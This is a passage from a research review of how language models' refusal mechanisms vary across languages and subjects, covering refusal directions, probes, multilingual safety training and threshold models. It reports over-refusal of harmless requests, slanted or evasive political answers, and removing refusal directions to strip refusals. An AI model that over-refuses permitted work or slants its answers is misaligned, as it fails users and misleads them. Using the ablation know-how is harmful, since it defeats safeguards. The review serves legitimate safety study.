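Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Wang and colleagues compute their refusal direction from requests, as Kompella and Mahajan do for their harmfulness direction. Kompella and Mahajan compute their refusal direction from the model's responses, and strengthening it caused at most one refusal in five attempts. If a refusal direction is defined as one whose strength changes whether the model refuses, their harmfulness direction fits the definition, but their refusal direction may not. The near right angle in Sarvam therefore doesn't contradict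 the finding that one direction controls refusal in many languages.

Differences in language and model explain more of the gap between a cosine of 0.9 in Sarvam and one near zero for Bashkir in Qwen2.5-14B, and both figures can be correct. Sarvam's developers built it for Hindi and Tamil, whereas Qwen was probably trained on very little Bashkir. Sarvam also wrote 90% to 95% of its reasoning in Latin characters when the request was in an Indian language, which suggests it was reasoning mostly in English. A model that reasons in English can apply what it learned about harm in English more easily than one that answers directly.

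Measures of separation can also give conflicting results for the same language. The silhouette score for Yoruba was 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.09 in Qwen2.5-14B, although the larger model refused harmful Yoruba requests more often. The score depends on the layer and on how spread out the activations are, so a difference between two models' scores may have little to do with how well they recognise harm.

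Even the refusal rates these studies try to explain are uncertain. Two studies tested Gemma-2-9B on 572 harmful requests in Yoruba from PolyRefuse. Wang and colleagues translated the responses into English before judging them and found that Gemma refused 43% of the requests. Aziz and colleagues judged the original responses and found that it refused 67%, along with 30% of harmless requests. Some of those "refusals" may have been replies saying that Gemma did not understand the request, which would not show that it recognised harm.

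## Do different subjects use different refusal mechanisms?

In small open models, refusals of different kinds of harmful request seem to share much of one mechanism. Models seem to handle Chinese political subjects differently. Most models that researchers have examined represent political sensitivity and harmfulness along almost unrelated directions, and some give slanted answers to sensitive questions instead of refusing.

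The threshold formula can describe either arrangement. If one mechanism serves every subject, the log-odds of refusing a request x about subject k are

b(s(x) − T_k)

Every subject uses the same score but has its own threshold. If each subject has its own mechanism, the log-odds are

b_k(s_k(x) − T_k)

where s_k(x) is the request's score along a direction specific to that subject. Refusal rates alone can't show which formula is right, because either can produce any refusal rate for each subject. Interventions are more informative. Removing a shared direction should reduce refusals on every subject, while removing one subject's direction should leave the others unchanged.

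### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of request in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat. Six categories covered safety and content policy, such as hate speech and help with crime. Four covered requests that a model can't properly answer because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks or treat the model as a person. The last contained harmless requests that sound harmful.

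For each category, the researchers computed a direction from the average activations on 32 requests in that category and 32 ordinary harmless requests. The table shows how similar the directions were in Gemma for four harmful subjects from one data set and the four categories of unanswerable request.

| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Same category, different samples of requests | 0.97–0.99 |
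| Two harmful subjects | 0.73–0.92 |
| Two categories of unanswerable request | 0.46–0.80 |
| A harmful subject and a category of unanswerable request | 0.33–0.67 |

The differences between categories are too large to come from the choice of sample. But ten of the 11 directions were computed using the same pool of harmless requests, which raises the cosines between them. Suppose the average activations for hate speech, incomplete requests and harmless requests form an equilateral triangle. The directions from harmless requests to the other two are then 60 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.5 even if hate speech and incomplete requests have nothing else in common.

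The cosines in the last row are therefore about what we would expect for unrelated categories. Those between harmful subjects are higher, which suggests that these subjects have something else in common. Part of that may be the style of their shared data set, though the direction for crime was also close (0.89) to a safety direction from a different data set.

An intervention gives better evidence that different subjects share a refusal mechanism. When Joad and colleagues removed a single safety direction from Gemma, the model refused 0% to 15% of safety and content-policy requests, all of which it had refused before. It still refused 34% to 45% of unanswerable requests. Most refusals of harmful requests therefore depended on one direction, whatever the subject, while many other refusals did not need it.

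If removing a direction has no effect on refusals, that is weaker evidence of a separate mechanism, because a direction can fail for reasons unrelated to subject. The researchers computed two directions from different samples of one safety data set, both concerning the same general subject. Removing the first stopped 96% of Gemma's refusals in the safety, content-policy and over-refusal categories, but removing the second stopped only 2.5%.

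### Whether a model refuses and how it refuses

Joad and colleagues also strengthened each of the 11 directions in turn, and each time Gemma refused at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. They conclude that the directions act like a single control that makes the model refuse more or less often.

The directions have similar effects, but they are not interchangeable. Their differences are hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything. With a weaker push, Gemma refused 91% to 99% of the harmful requests, but the rate for harmless ones ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction. The directions for unanswerable requests caused the least over-refusal.

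The directions also changed the reasons the model gave for refusing. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals of harmful requests cited its nature or abilities. When asked for help with theft, for example, it replied that it was not a person and couldn't steal anything. With the direction for hate speech, 72% of its refusals cited safety or ethics. The effect was less consistent in the other two models, where the "person" direction mostly produced safety refusals. An LLM judge labelled the reasons, using 25 requests for each direction.

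Models also vary the style of their refusals without any intervention. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found five groups of harmful subjects that models refused in different ways. Refusals about suicide and self-harm were the most sympathetic, though about 40% of them still expressed a negative judgement. These differences don't require separate mechanisms for deciding whether to refuse, because a model could make that decision in one way and then choose words to suit the subject.

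Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into a larger set of features that are often easier to interpret. Joad and colleagues used them to list, for each category, the 1,000 features most associated with refusal, out of 16,384 at one layer. At each of the three layers they examined in Gemma, any two lists shared at least 731 features. The paper also reports that about 880 features appeared in all 11 lists, but this can't be right if some pairs share fewer. The shared pool of harmless requests may again have made the categories look more alike.

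*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), a later study of Gemma-2-9B, compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the system prompt. Removing the features associated with either kind mainly reduced refusals of that kind, and the effects were strongest at different layers. This suggests that the mechanisms are partly separate, but protecting a system prompt is very different from refusing to help with a crime. Running the same test on fraud and weapons would give better evidence of whether refusal mechanisms differ between harmful subjects.

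### Is the difference just the topic?

Topic alone is unlikely to explain why the 11 categories have different directions. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the topic of every request without seeing its category, then grouped the labels into 18 topics. Politics and law appeared in all 11 categories, and technology and health each appeared in ten. No topic made up more than 12% of the requests.

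They then rewrote requests to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, and recomputed the directions. Rewriting harmful requests as ones beyond the model's abilities gave a direction that raised the number of refusals citing inability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewrites, three raised the number of safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could be chance, and two produced no increase.

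These checks show that the reason for a refusal can affect its direction even when the topic stays the same. They don't rule out an effect of topic. Testing for one would require changing the topic while keeping the reason for refusing and the severity of the request the same.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model could also recognise harm differently in different subjects, even if the same step produces the refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They read activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn.

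At the first point, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer looked like other harmful requests. At the second point, the activations clustered by whether the model would answer or refuse, so the same request looked like the harmless ones that the model answered. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1.

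Strengthening either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions did different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction left it at "No".

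The second result is ambiguous, because "No" is also a word that a refusal might use. The answers about harmful requests are clearer evidence, because Zhao and colleagues found that strengthening the refusal direction produced "No" there too. If that direction represented harm, strengthening it should have made "Certainly" more likely. It seems to push the model towards words of refusal, whatever the question. In a discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues accepted that this effect may be shallower than a decision not to answer.

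They also report that the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. *harmfulness directions in olmo* similarly found that subcategories of harm in Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had related directions rather than a single shared one. Neither formula at the start of this section describes this arrangement exactly, because each subject has its own score, as in the second formula, but the scores feed into a shared refusal step.

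A shared refusal step could explain why training on one subject affects others. For example, after Qwen3-8B learned to refuse political persuasion, it refused harmless requests on other subjects more often. Zhao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a shared step could also explain the opposite effect, in which training a model to accept unsafe requests in one area makes it less safe in others.

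Over-refusals fit this explanation less well. If a model refuses a harmless request only because the request's score is too high, the request's activations should move in the same direction as those of refused harmful requests. But in Gemma, Joad and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the directions for refused harmless and refused harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also found that activations for over-refused requests overlapped with those for requests the model answered. That overlap conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused harmless requests look like other refused requests by the end of the prompt. The studies used different models and requests, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

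### Why a perfect probe may mean nothing

Political censorship is a useful comparison because a model may have learned to restrict a subject that isn't dangerous in the usual sense. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) studied nine open models from five companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Microsoft. Frank wrote 24 prompts on six subjects sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and matched each with a control prompt on another subject.

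A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, separated the two sets perfectly in every model. But probes separated questions about food from questions about technology just as well. In Qwen3-8B, a probe separated the 48 prompts perfectly even after Frank shuffled their labels at random.

A perfect score on the training prompts is no evidence that the model represents political sensitivity, because the probe could fit almost any labels. On a flat page, a straight line can separate any three points into any two groups, as long as the points aren't all on one line. In general, a probe with d dimensions can do this for d + 1 points. Qwen3-8B has 4,096 activations at each layer, so a probe could fit almost any labelling of 4,097 prompts, and 48 are far too few to test it.

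A fairer test is to train the probe on five subjects and use it to classify the sixth. In Frank's cross-validation tests, shuffled labels then give about 50% accuracy, which is chance. With the real labels, accuracy on the held-out subjects averaged 94% to 100% across eight models. These averages use each model's best layer, which was chosen after seeing the results. Over a fixed range of middle and later layers, accuracy fell to 79% for GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and 83% for Phi-4.

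The controls in this test were not about sensitive Chinese subjects, so the probe could have learned to recognise Chinese politics in general. Adding uncontroversial questions about Chinese government to the controls would show whether it had learned anything about sensitivity.

The same caution applies to probes for harm. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish ten categories of harm and tested it on new prompts. The classifier was already quite accurate after the model's first layer, with an average AUC of 0.90. The model has done little processing by then, so the classifier may have relied mostly on the words in the prompt.

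### Are politics and harm connected?

Frank compared each model's political direction with a safety direction computed from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The cosine between them stayed within 0.07 of zero in the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Microsoft. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine about 0.016 from zero, so the political and safety directions have very little in common. Frank computed them with separate sets of control prompts, which avoids the problem that raised the cosines between categories in Gemma.

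In GLM-4, by contrast, the cosine was 0.93 in an early layer but fell to about zero in later ones. When Frank used a broader set of political prompts, the early-layer cosine dropped to 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero. GLM-4 may treat some narrow political subjects like harmful ones, but the evidence depends on the choice of prompts.

The cosine also depends on the number of prompts. For another model, Yi-1.5-9B, it fell from 0.83 with eight pairs of safety prompts to 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons, but the political directions are based on only 24.

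Two unrelated directions could still lead to the same refusal step. Frank reports that removing the safety direction from Qwen3-8B also removed political censorship, which would support this. But of the responses that people classified after that intervention, 35% were still refusals and 23% were evasive. These figures combine several intervention strengths, so the effect could still have been strong at some of them.

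Removing the political direction had clearer effects in Qwen3-8B. The refusals disappeared, but 39% of the responses described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, another 20% gave the wrong date, and only 1% were accurate. The direction seems to have encoded facts about the subject as well as a tendency to refuse.

Frank says that three other models gave accurate answers after the same intervention. The evidence for a change is weak, because accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32 and evasive ones fell from six to four. Refusals were also rare before the intervention. DeepSeek's model refused only 4.2% of prompts, and removing an irrelevant direction, such as one for formality, could change its refusal rate by the same amount.

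### Routing

The threshold formula has only two outcomes. Routing, the learned step from a recognised subject to a kind of response, extends the formula to cover slanted and evasive answers. Frank uses the term to describe how a model behaves under intervention, so routing doesn't have to correspond to a single component.

The case for different refusal mechanisms rests on models that recognise the same subjects but respond to them differently. People labelled 32 Chinese-language responses from each of four models, and a response could have more than one label. The second column of the table gives the probe's accuracy on held-out subjects.

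| Model | Probe accuracy | Government line | Accurate | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 94% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 94% | 78% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 95% | 0% | 88% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99% | 9% | 34% | 59% | 0% |

Counting only refusals would make GLM-4 look the most restrictive of the four, although it gave by far the most accurate answers. Two reviewers agreed perfectly on which responses were refusals and fairly well on which followed the government's line, but much less on which were evasive. The test used only 16 different prompts, and each model answered them twice, once with an irrelevant direction removed. Even with so few prompts, the differences between Qwen and GLM-4 are much too large to be chance.

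Refusals could differ between subjects because of different routing or differences in training data. A probe can detect a subject even if the model doesn't encode accurate facts about it.

Routing may also depend on language. Frank reports that six of eight models answered factually in English but refused or slanted their answers in Chinese. The table gives the number of refusals and the average slant of the other Chinese answers, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda).

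| Model | Refused in English, of 32 | Refused in Chinese, of 16 | Slant in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-9B | 0 | 3 | 3.75 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 | 3 | 1.08 |
| Phi-4 | 0 | 3 | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0 | 2 | 3.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

GLM-Z1 is the best example of refusals that lack of knowledge can't easily explain. It answered all 32 English prompts in accurate detail but refused some Chinese prompts on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Qwen3-8B refused 12.5% of the English prompts and 25% of the Chinese ones, but language may not be the reason. The Chinese prompts were all accusatory or provocative, while half of the English ones were milder. If all four of its English refusals were of the harsher prompts, it refused 25% of comparable prompts in both languages.

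The difference in tone also weakens Frank's claim that the refusals fit a threshold based on severity. Frank says that Chinese models refused even neutral questions about Tiananmen, whereas Phi-4 refused only harsher ones. But Phi-4 refused only in Chinese, and it received no neutral questions in that language.

Refusals in Chinese rose from one of 16 prompts (6%) in Qwen2.5 to four (25%) in Qwen3, then fell to zero in Qwen3.5, while the average slant rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then 5.00. This resembles the shift from refusal to slanted answers that Yang and colleagues found in Qwen's vision models. However, the sample is small, and two of Qwen3.5-9B's "answers" were short stock messages that could count as refusals.

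The slant scores came from a single LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and nobody checked the top scores for Qwen3.5 against human labels. In a separate set of 96 responses, Gemini labelled 43 as politically evasive, but a human reviewer agreed on only 14. Small samples can also mislead. In Frank's larger survey, Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than matched Western ones when tested with eight prompts, but the difference fell to nine points with 32 prompts.

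### Different thresholds within politics

A follow-up study, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), gives some support to the idea of one political mechanism with several thresholds. Frank gave Qwen3-8B eight prompts in each of 15 political categories, and the model refused all eight about Tiananmen but only one of the other 112. When Frank strengthened the political direction, the model also began to refuse prompts in other categories, at strengths that varied by category. The first formula predicts this pattern if subjects share a score but have different thresholds, but requests that start with different scores would also produce it.

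Frank also looked for the components that do the routing, focusing on attention heads, which move information between parts of the text. In Qwen3-8B, one head responded to the sensitive words in a prompt and influenced several later heads, which strengthened the signal for refusal. Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B had a similar arrangement in different places.

No single head controlled the response. Phi-4-mini still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests after Frank switched off the first head in the sequence, but it refused only 8 after Frank intervened on a group of heads across several layers. Frank tested political prompts in Qwen and harmful requests in Phi, so the similarity between the two doesn't show that political and harmful requests use the same heads in either model. Testing the same heads on both kinds of request in one model would address that directly.

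## What does training in more languages change?

Safety training in many languages also makes models safer in languages that the training left out. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety data in 44 languages. Its rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests fell from 16.0% to 2.0% in the trained languages other than English, and to 2.1% in 16 languages left out of the training data.

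Such experiments are evidence about causes as well as remedies. If training only in English leaves a gap and training in more languages closes it, the training data is probably partly responsible. If training in some languages helps in others, the languages must share part of the mechanism. The evidence for a shared mechanism is good, but findings conflict on whether English data alone is enough.

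### Making safety data from templates

Multilingual safety data is scarce partly because well-trained models often refuse to translate harmful requests, and native speakers are slow and expensive to recruit. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore have a language model first replace the harmful words in an English request with labelled blanks, then translate the harmless template, and finally fill the blanks in the new language.

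Filling the blanks in a template with harmful words produces a harmful request, while filling them with innocent words produces a harmless request with nearly the same wording. A third version uses local groups, events and institutions. The training set was built from 2,000 English requests. A separate test set, built from 200 HarmBench requests, covers 60 languages.

Matched pairs are a stricter test of over-refusal than ordinary instructions. But safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked in these pairs, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones, so some of the over-refusals below were probably reasonable.

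Released models vary a lot on this test. Olmo-3.1-32B answered none of the original English requests unsafely, but it answered 13.7% of the translated ones unsafely. Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe answers more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Qwen3.5-27B stayed below 1% in both and refused only 3.5% of the harmless requests. We can't tell from these scores whether Qwen's developer trained it to refuse in more languages or just built a model that understands them better.

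Using local names in requests lowered the rate of unsafe answers for five of seven leading models and raised it for Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model. But local and generic versions of a request often got unsafe answers on different subjects, so testing only one kind would miss some failures.

### Better judgement or more refusal?

The models were first trained on examples of refusals and helpful answers, mixed with general instructions, and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two responses to the same request more likely. The table gives averages for languages other than English on the HarmBench requests, before training and after both stages. The values of d′ and c are rough because every response that wasn't unsafe counts as a refusal.

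| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, before | 10.3% | 10.3% | 2.53 | 0.00 |
| Apertus-8B, after | 1.4% | 6.3% | 3.73 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 15.9% | 4.5% | 2.69 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 2.0% | 5.3% | 3.67 | −0.22 |
| Olmo-3-7B, before | 21.5% | 2.7% | 2.72 | 0.57 |
| Olmo-3-7B, after | 2.9% | 19.8% | 2.74 | −0.52 |

Apertus and Llama became better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, but Olmo did not. Its d′, which measures that separation, stayed the same, while its c, which measures the threshold for refusing, fell by more than a standard deviation, as would happen if Olmo had only become more likely to refuse requests of both kinds. The three models would look equally improved if judged by attack success alone.

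On this test, training roughly removed the difference in threshold (c) between English and the other languages, but not the difference in separation (d′). Before training, Olmo's c in English was −0.48, close to the value it reached in other languages after training. Its d′ in English was 3.49, and the other languages remained below that after training. On a second test, drawn from the same source as the training data, Olmo's d′ did rise, from 2.90 to 3.50, and the familiar kinds of request may have helped.

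Llama's result also depends on which harmless requests are used to test it. Its over-refusal rate barely changed on the matched pairs, but it rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, an English collection of requests that sound harmful but are meant to be harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues think that about a fifth of OR-Bench's requests are actually harmful, which could account for much of the rise.

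### Languages left out of the training

The next table compares the 43 non-English languages used in training with the 16 left out. The over-refusal figures are averages of the paper's results for each language.

| Model | Unsafe answers, trained | Unsafe answers, left out | Harmless refused, trained | Harmless refused, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 11.4% → 6.5% | 6.9% → 5.7% |
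| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 4.0% → 6.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 2.6% → 22.1% | 2.3% → 14.1% |

Olmo's over-refusal spread to the new languages along with its safety. This is further evidence of a shared mechanism. It also means that a fault in the training data can spread to languages that nobody tested.

Several of the languages left out have close relatives in the training set. Bosnian is very similar to Croatian, and Catalan shares much of its vocabulary with Spanish, so a model could transfer refusals by recognising shared words. Basque and Georgian are better tests of transfer because neither has a close relative among the trained languages. Llama's unsafe answers fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian.

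Transfer was weaker in some African languages. Apertus's rate of unsafe answers fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. Olmo's rate in Amharic, which was in its training data, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. That rise may be noise, because at least one language in Olmo's results has fewer than 30 responses that the judge could score, and 3 unsafe answers out of 13 would give 23.1%.

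The main results don't include a model given the same amount of safety training in English alone. Unsafe answers fell in English too (from 9.9% to 0.2% for Llama), so some of the improvement in other languages may come from the extra safety training, regardless of its language.

### Is English enough?

Krasnodębska and colleagues included an English-only training run. They started with versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B that other people had modified to remove most refusals, then used DPO to teach the models to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. Their data set, RefusEU, has 2,889 training examples in each of 12 European languages. The table gives the share of harmful responses in the six lower-resource languages.

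| Training data | Examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

The larger model's results fit the idea that English data leaves a gap that multilingual data closes, but the smaller model's results don't. Training the smaller model in English alone removed nearly all of its harmful responses. Training it in all 12 languages gave the worst result of the four, although the paper's text describes 12-language training as the best for both models.

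The full set is also 12 times as large as the English one. The researchers separately trained the smaller model on each of 11 languages, using equal amounts of data. In four of the six lower-resource languages, English training left fewer harmful responses than training in the language itself. In Latvian, the rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Latvian training cut the rate in English only from 74.7% to 35.0%. Transfer runs in both directions, but is much stronger from English.

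The smaller model may have taken the same shortcut as gpt-oss-20b, which almost always refused in English. After English-only training, the smaller model replied in the user's language to only 47% of requests in the lower-resource group, while the larger model almost always did. That shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller model answered 76% of Polish requests in Polish and still gave harmful responses to only 2%.

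Unfamiliar subjects probably didn't cause the larger model's gap. The test in every language has 100 requests in each of the same 14 harm categories, yet after English-only training the model's rate of harmful responses ranged from 2.1% in Polish to 19.8% in Slovenian. The paper doesn't break these rates down by category, so it can't show whether refusals transfer better for, say, fraud than for weapons.

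A smaller experiment supports a middle position. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, Al Sahili (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The share of safe responses across five languages rose from 37% to 66% with English data, to 81% with translated requests, and to 83% when the model's reasoning was also in the user's language. English data produced more than half of the gain. The last increase is too small to show much in a single experiment.

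### Training on meaning rather than language

A model that can refuse a request in English may be able to learn to refuse it in other languages without anyone writing new refusals. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, used one model as both teacher and student. The teacher copy received a harmful request in, for example, Bengali, along with its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The student copy received only the Bengali request and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each word.

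Training on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali reduced Llama-3-8B's failure rate in Swahili, which was not a training language, from 69.5% to 4.1%. Qwen3-8B's rate fell less, from 94.9% to 63.8%, but most of its remaining failures were invalid responses (57.1% of all responses) rather than unsafe ones (6.7%). The model often reasoned safely in English and then couldn't write a usable answer in Swahili, so more safety training would not have solved its main problem.

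Other methods are designed to make the model's internal representations consistent across languages. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the training objective that pushes representations in different languages to point in the same direction. The paper reports safer responses in several languages with little effect on general usefulness.

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for the layer where activations group most strongly by meaning instead of by language. In the models they tested, it was 44% to 68% of the way through the network. They train a small classifier at that layer to recognise harmful requests, then train the model to use the classifier's output when responding. With safety data only in English, Chinese and Korean, this method cut Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate in Swahili from 56% to 13% on one test, while ordinary training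 methods left it between 44% and 57%.

In Llama-3.1-8B, moving the classifier from the chosen layer to the last layer raised the average failure rate across ten languages from 2.8% to 8.0%, which was worse than the best ordinary method (4.4%). This fits the idea that models represent harm similarly across languages in the middle of the network but learn refusals that depend more on language. However, on translated HarmBench requests in Bengali, at least one ordinary method did slightly better than the classifier method in both Qwen and Llama.

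The Swahili figures for Qwen may also include many unusable responses. *LASA* and the self-distillation study both use the scoring from *MPO* (2025), an earlier training method. Qin and colleagues say that this scoring counts invalid responses as failures. Scoring makes a large difference. On MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, untrained Llama-3.1-8B failed 21% of the time in the *LASA* tests. Neuwinger and colleagues found that it gave unsafe answers only 3.3% of the time outside English. Under their scoring, the public *MPO* model did no better, at 3.9%.

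English training data may improve safety in more languages if training changes the right parts of the model. *One Anchor for All* (2026) reports that, in models that also interpret images, English-only training improved safety in unseen languages when it updated only the neurons that English shares with other languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trains a larger set of components, because the shared ones do not make up the whole refusal mechanism in high-resource languages. Both methods depend on refusal being partly shared across languages, and their results support that assumption.

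### What the training costs

The models lost the most ability in mathematics. After the template training, Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, and Apertus's fell from 63.3% to 51.4%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama lost about eight points and Apertus lost none. General instructions made up nearly three-quarters of the training, so the safety examples may not have caused these losses.

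Krasnodębska and colleagues found almost no loss on a multilingual version of MMLU, where the larger model's average stayed within 0.3 points of its starting score. Multiple-choice scores can hold steady while other abilities get worse. On short writing tasks in the lower-resource languages, training in all 12 languages raised the larger model's fluency from 4.01 to 4.46 out of 5 but lowered its correctness from 4.15 to 3.31. The model may have learned to refuse harmless tasks, since fluent refusals would produce this pattern and every training example paired a harmful request with a refusal. The researchers did not measure over-refusal.

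The same doubt applies to Neuwinger and colleagues' most impressive result. In their test, a public model trained on RefusEU gave unsafe answers to 0.0% of MultiJail requests in nine languages, only one of which (Italian) was in its training data.

Self-distillation preserved ability better than giving the teacher ready-made refusals. Llama-3-8B's score on a multilingual knowledge test stayed at 48.2% with self-distillation but fell to 18.6% with the ready-made refusals. The main results include no test of over-refusal, and neither do those of *LASA*.

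None of these methods needs native speakers to write refusals. Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating responses at $650 for ordinary fine-tuning, $1,200 for methods that compare responses, and nothing for their own method. Their method still needs good translations of the requests, which they took from an existing collection. Native speakers are still needed for checking, as the disputed "harmless" labels in the template data show. Methods that adjust a model from a few examples, without retraining, need even less data.

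### Repair or replacement?

A method can close a gap between languages without fixing its cause. Krasnodębska and colleagues started with models that had lost most of their refusals, so their training may have built a new mechanism. *LASA* adds a classifier that the original model didn't have. Even in an unaltered model, training on thousands of Swahili refusals could link Swahili words directly to refusal and leave the original fault in place.

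Self-distillation comes closest to a repair, because the student learns only from how the same model behaves when it can see the English request. The model could therefore already refuse when given the English version, but the trained model may not use the same internal steps to refuse in Swahili. If it does, removing the refusal direction that was found in English before training should also remove most of the new Swahili refusals. If most of them remain, training has probably created a separate mechanism.

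## What would a mechanistic explanation have to account for?

No single mechanism explains all the ways refusal varies with language. A change in the refusal threshold, for example, can't explain Qwen2.5-7B's behaviour in Yoruba. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, the model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and 0.4% of harmless ones in English, but 43.5% and 39.8% in Yoruba. Moving the threshold would raise both rates or lower both, whereas here one fell and the other rose.

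### The facts to explain

An explanation in terms of a model's internals would have to cover six findings:

- Models refuse fewer harmful requests in languages with less text online, while still refusing few harmless ones.
- In some languages, models refuse more harmless requests than they do in English.
- Some refusals occur only in English.
- Political answers change form with language, for example from refusal to deflection.
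- A refusal direction computed in one language often works in others, but directions from some low-resource languages mostly don't work.
- Models differ widely on the same language.

Refusal rates for harmful requests don't follow a language's resource level exactly. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, compared with 80.6% to 92.7% in the nine other high-resource languages. It refused 50.5% in Korean, also well below its rates in the other medium-resource languages (67.0% to 79.7%).

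The refusal rate for harmless requests also varies. Across the three models that Aziz and colleagues tested, it averaged 1.1% in high-resource languages and 9.8% in low-resource ones. Without Yoruba, the low-resource average falls to 6.5%. The LLM judge also mislabelled about 7% of non-refusals in low-resource languages as refusals, so the models may not have refused more often in the low-resource languages other than Yoruba.

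Commercial models also over-refuse in some languages, though rarely. *HealMed* (2026) put 400 harmless medical questions to GPT-4o in each of nine languages. The model refused eight in Zulu (2.0%), six in Swahili (1.5%) and only two in the other seven languages combined, with none in English or German. Gemini-3-Flash refused none in any language. Over-refusal can also depend on the subject. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a report on the joint government test, found that one model often refused harmless requests about intellectual property in Farsi and was more cautious on that subject in Farsi than in English.

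Resource level does not explain some differences between languages. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 22 models in eight languages on requests that could shift power from some people to others. Inkling, an American model, refused 13.7% of these requests in English and 29.2% in Spanish. The researchers shuffled the language labels to estimate how far apart the highest and lowest of the eight rates would be by chance. The estimate was 3.3 percentage points, compared with an actual gap of 15.5.

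### Extending the threshold formula

The threshold formula can describe these differences if the score, steepness and threshold may each vary with language ℓ and subject k:

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b_ℓk(s_ℓk(x) − T_ℓk)))

Suppose every harmful request in English scores 3, every harmless one scores 0, the threshold is 1.5 and the steepness is 2. The table shows four changes that would each lower refusal of harmful requests to 73% in a second language.

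| Change in the second language | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5% |
| Threshold rises by 1 | 73% | 0.7% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 73% | 0.7% |
| Only harmful scores fall by 1 | 73% | 5% |
| Steepness falls from 2 to 0.67 | 73% | 27% |

A simple subtraction helps to tell these changes apart. If s_H and s_N are the scores of harmful and harmless requests, then

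log-odds of refusing harmful − log-odds of refusing harmless = b(s_H − s_N)

Taking the difference cancels out the threshold and any change that moves all scores equally. For Qwen, the difference is 7.7 in English but only 0.2 in Yoruba, so either the steepness or the gap between the scores must be much smaller in Yoruba.

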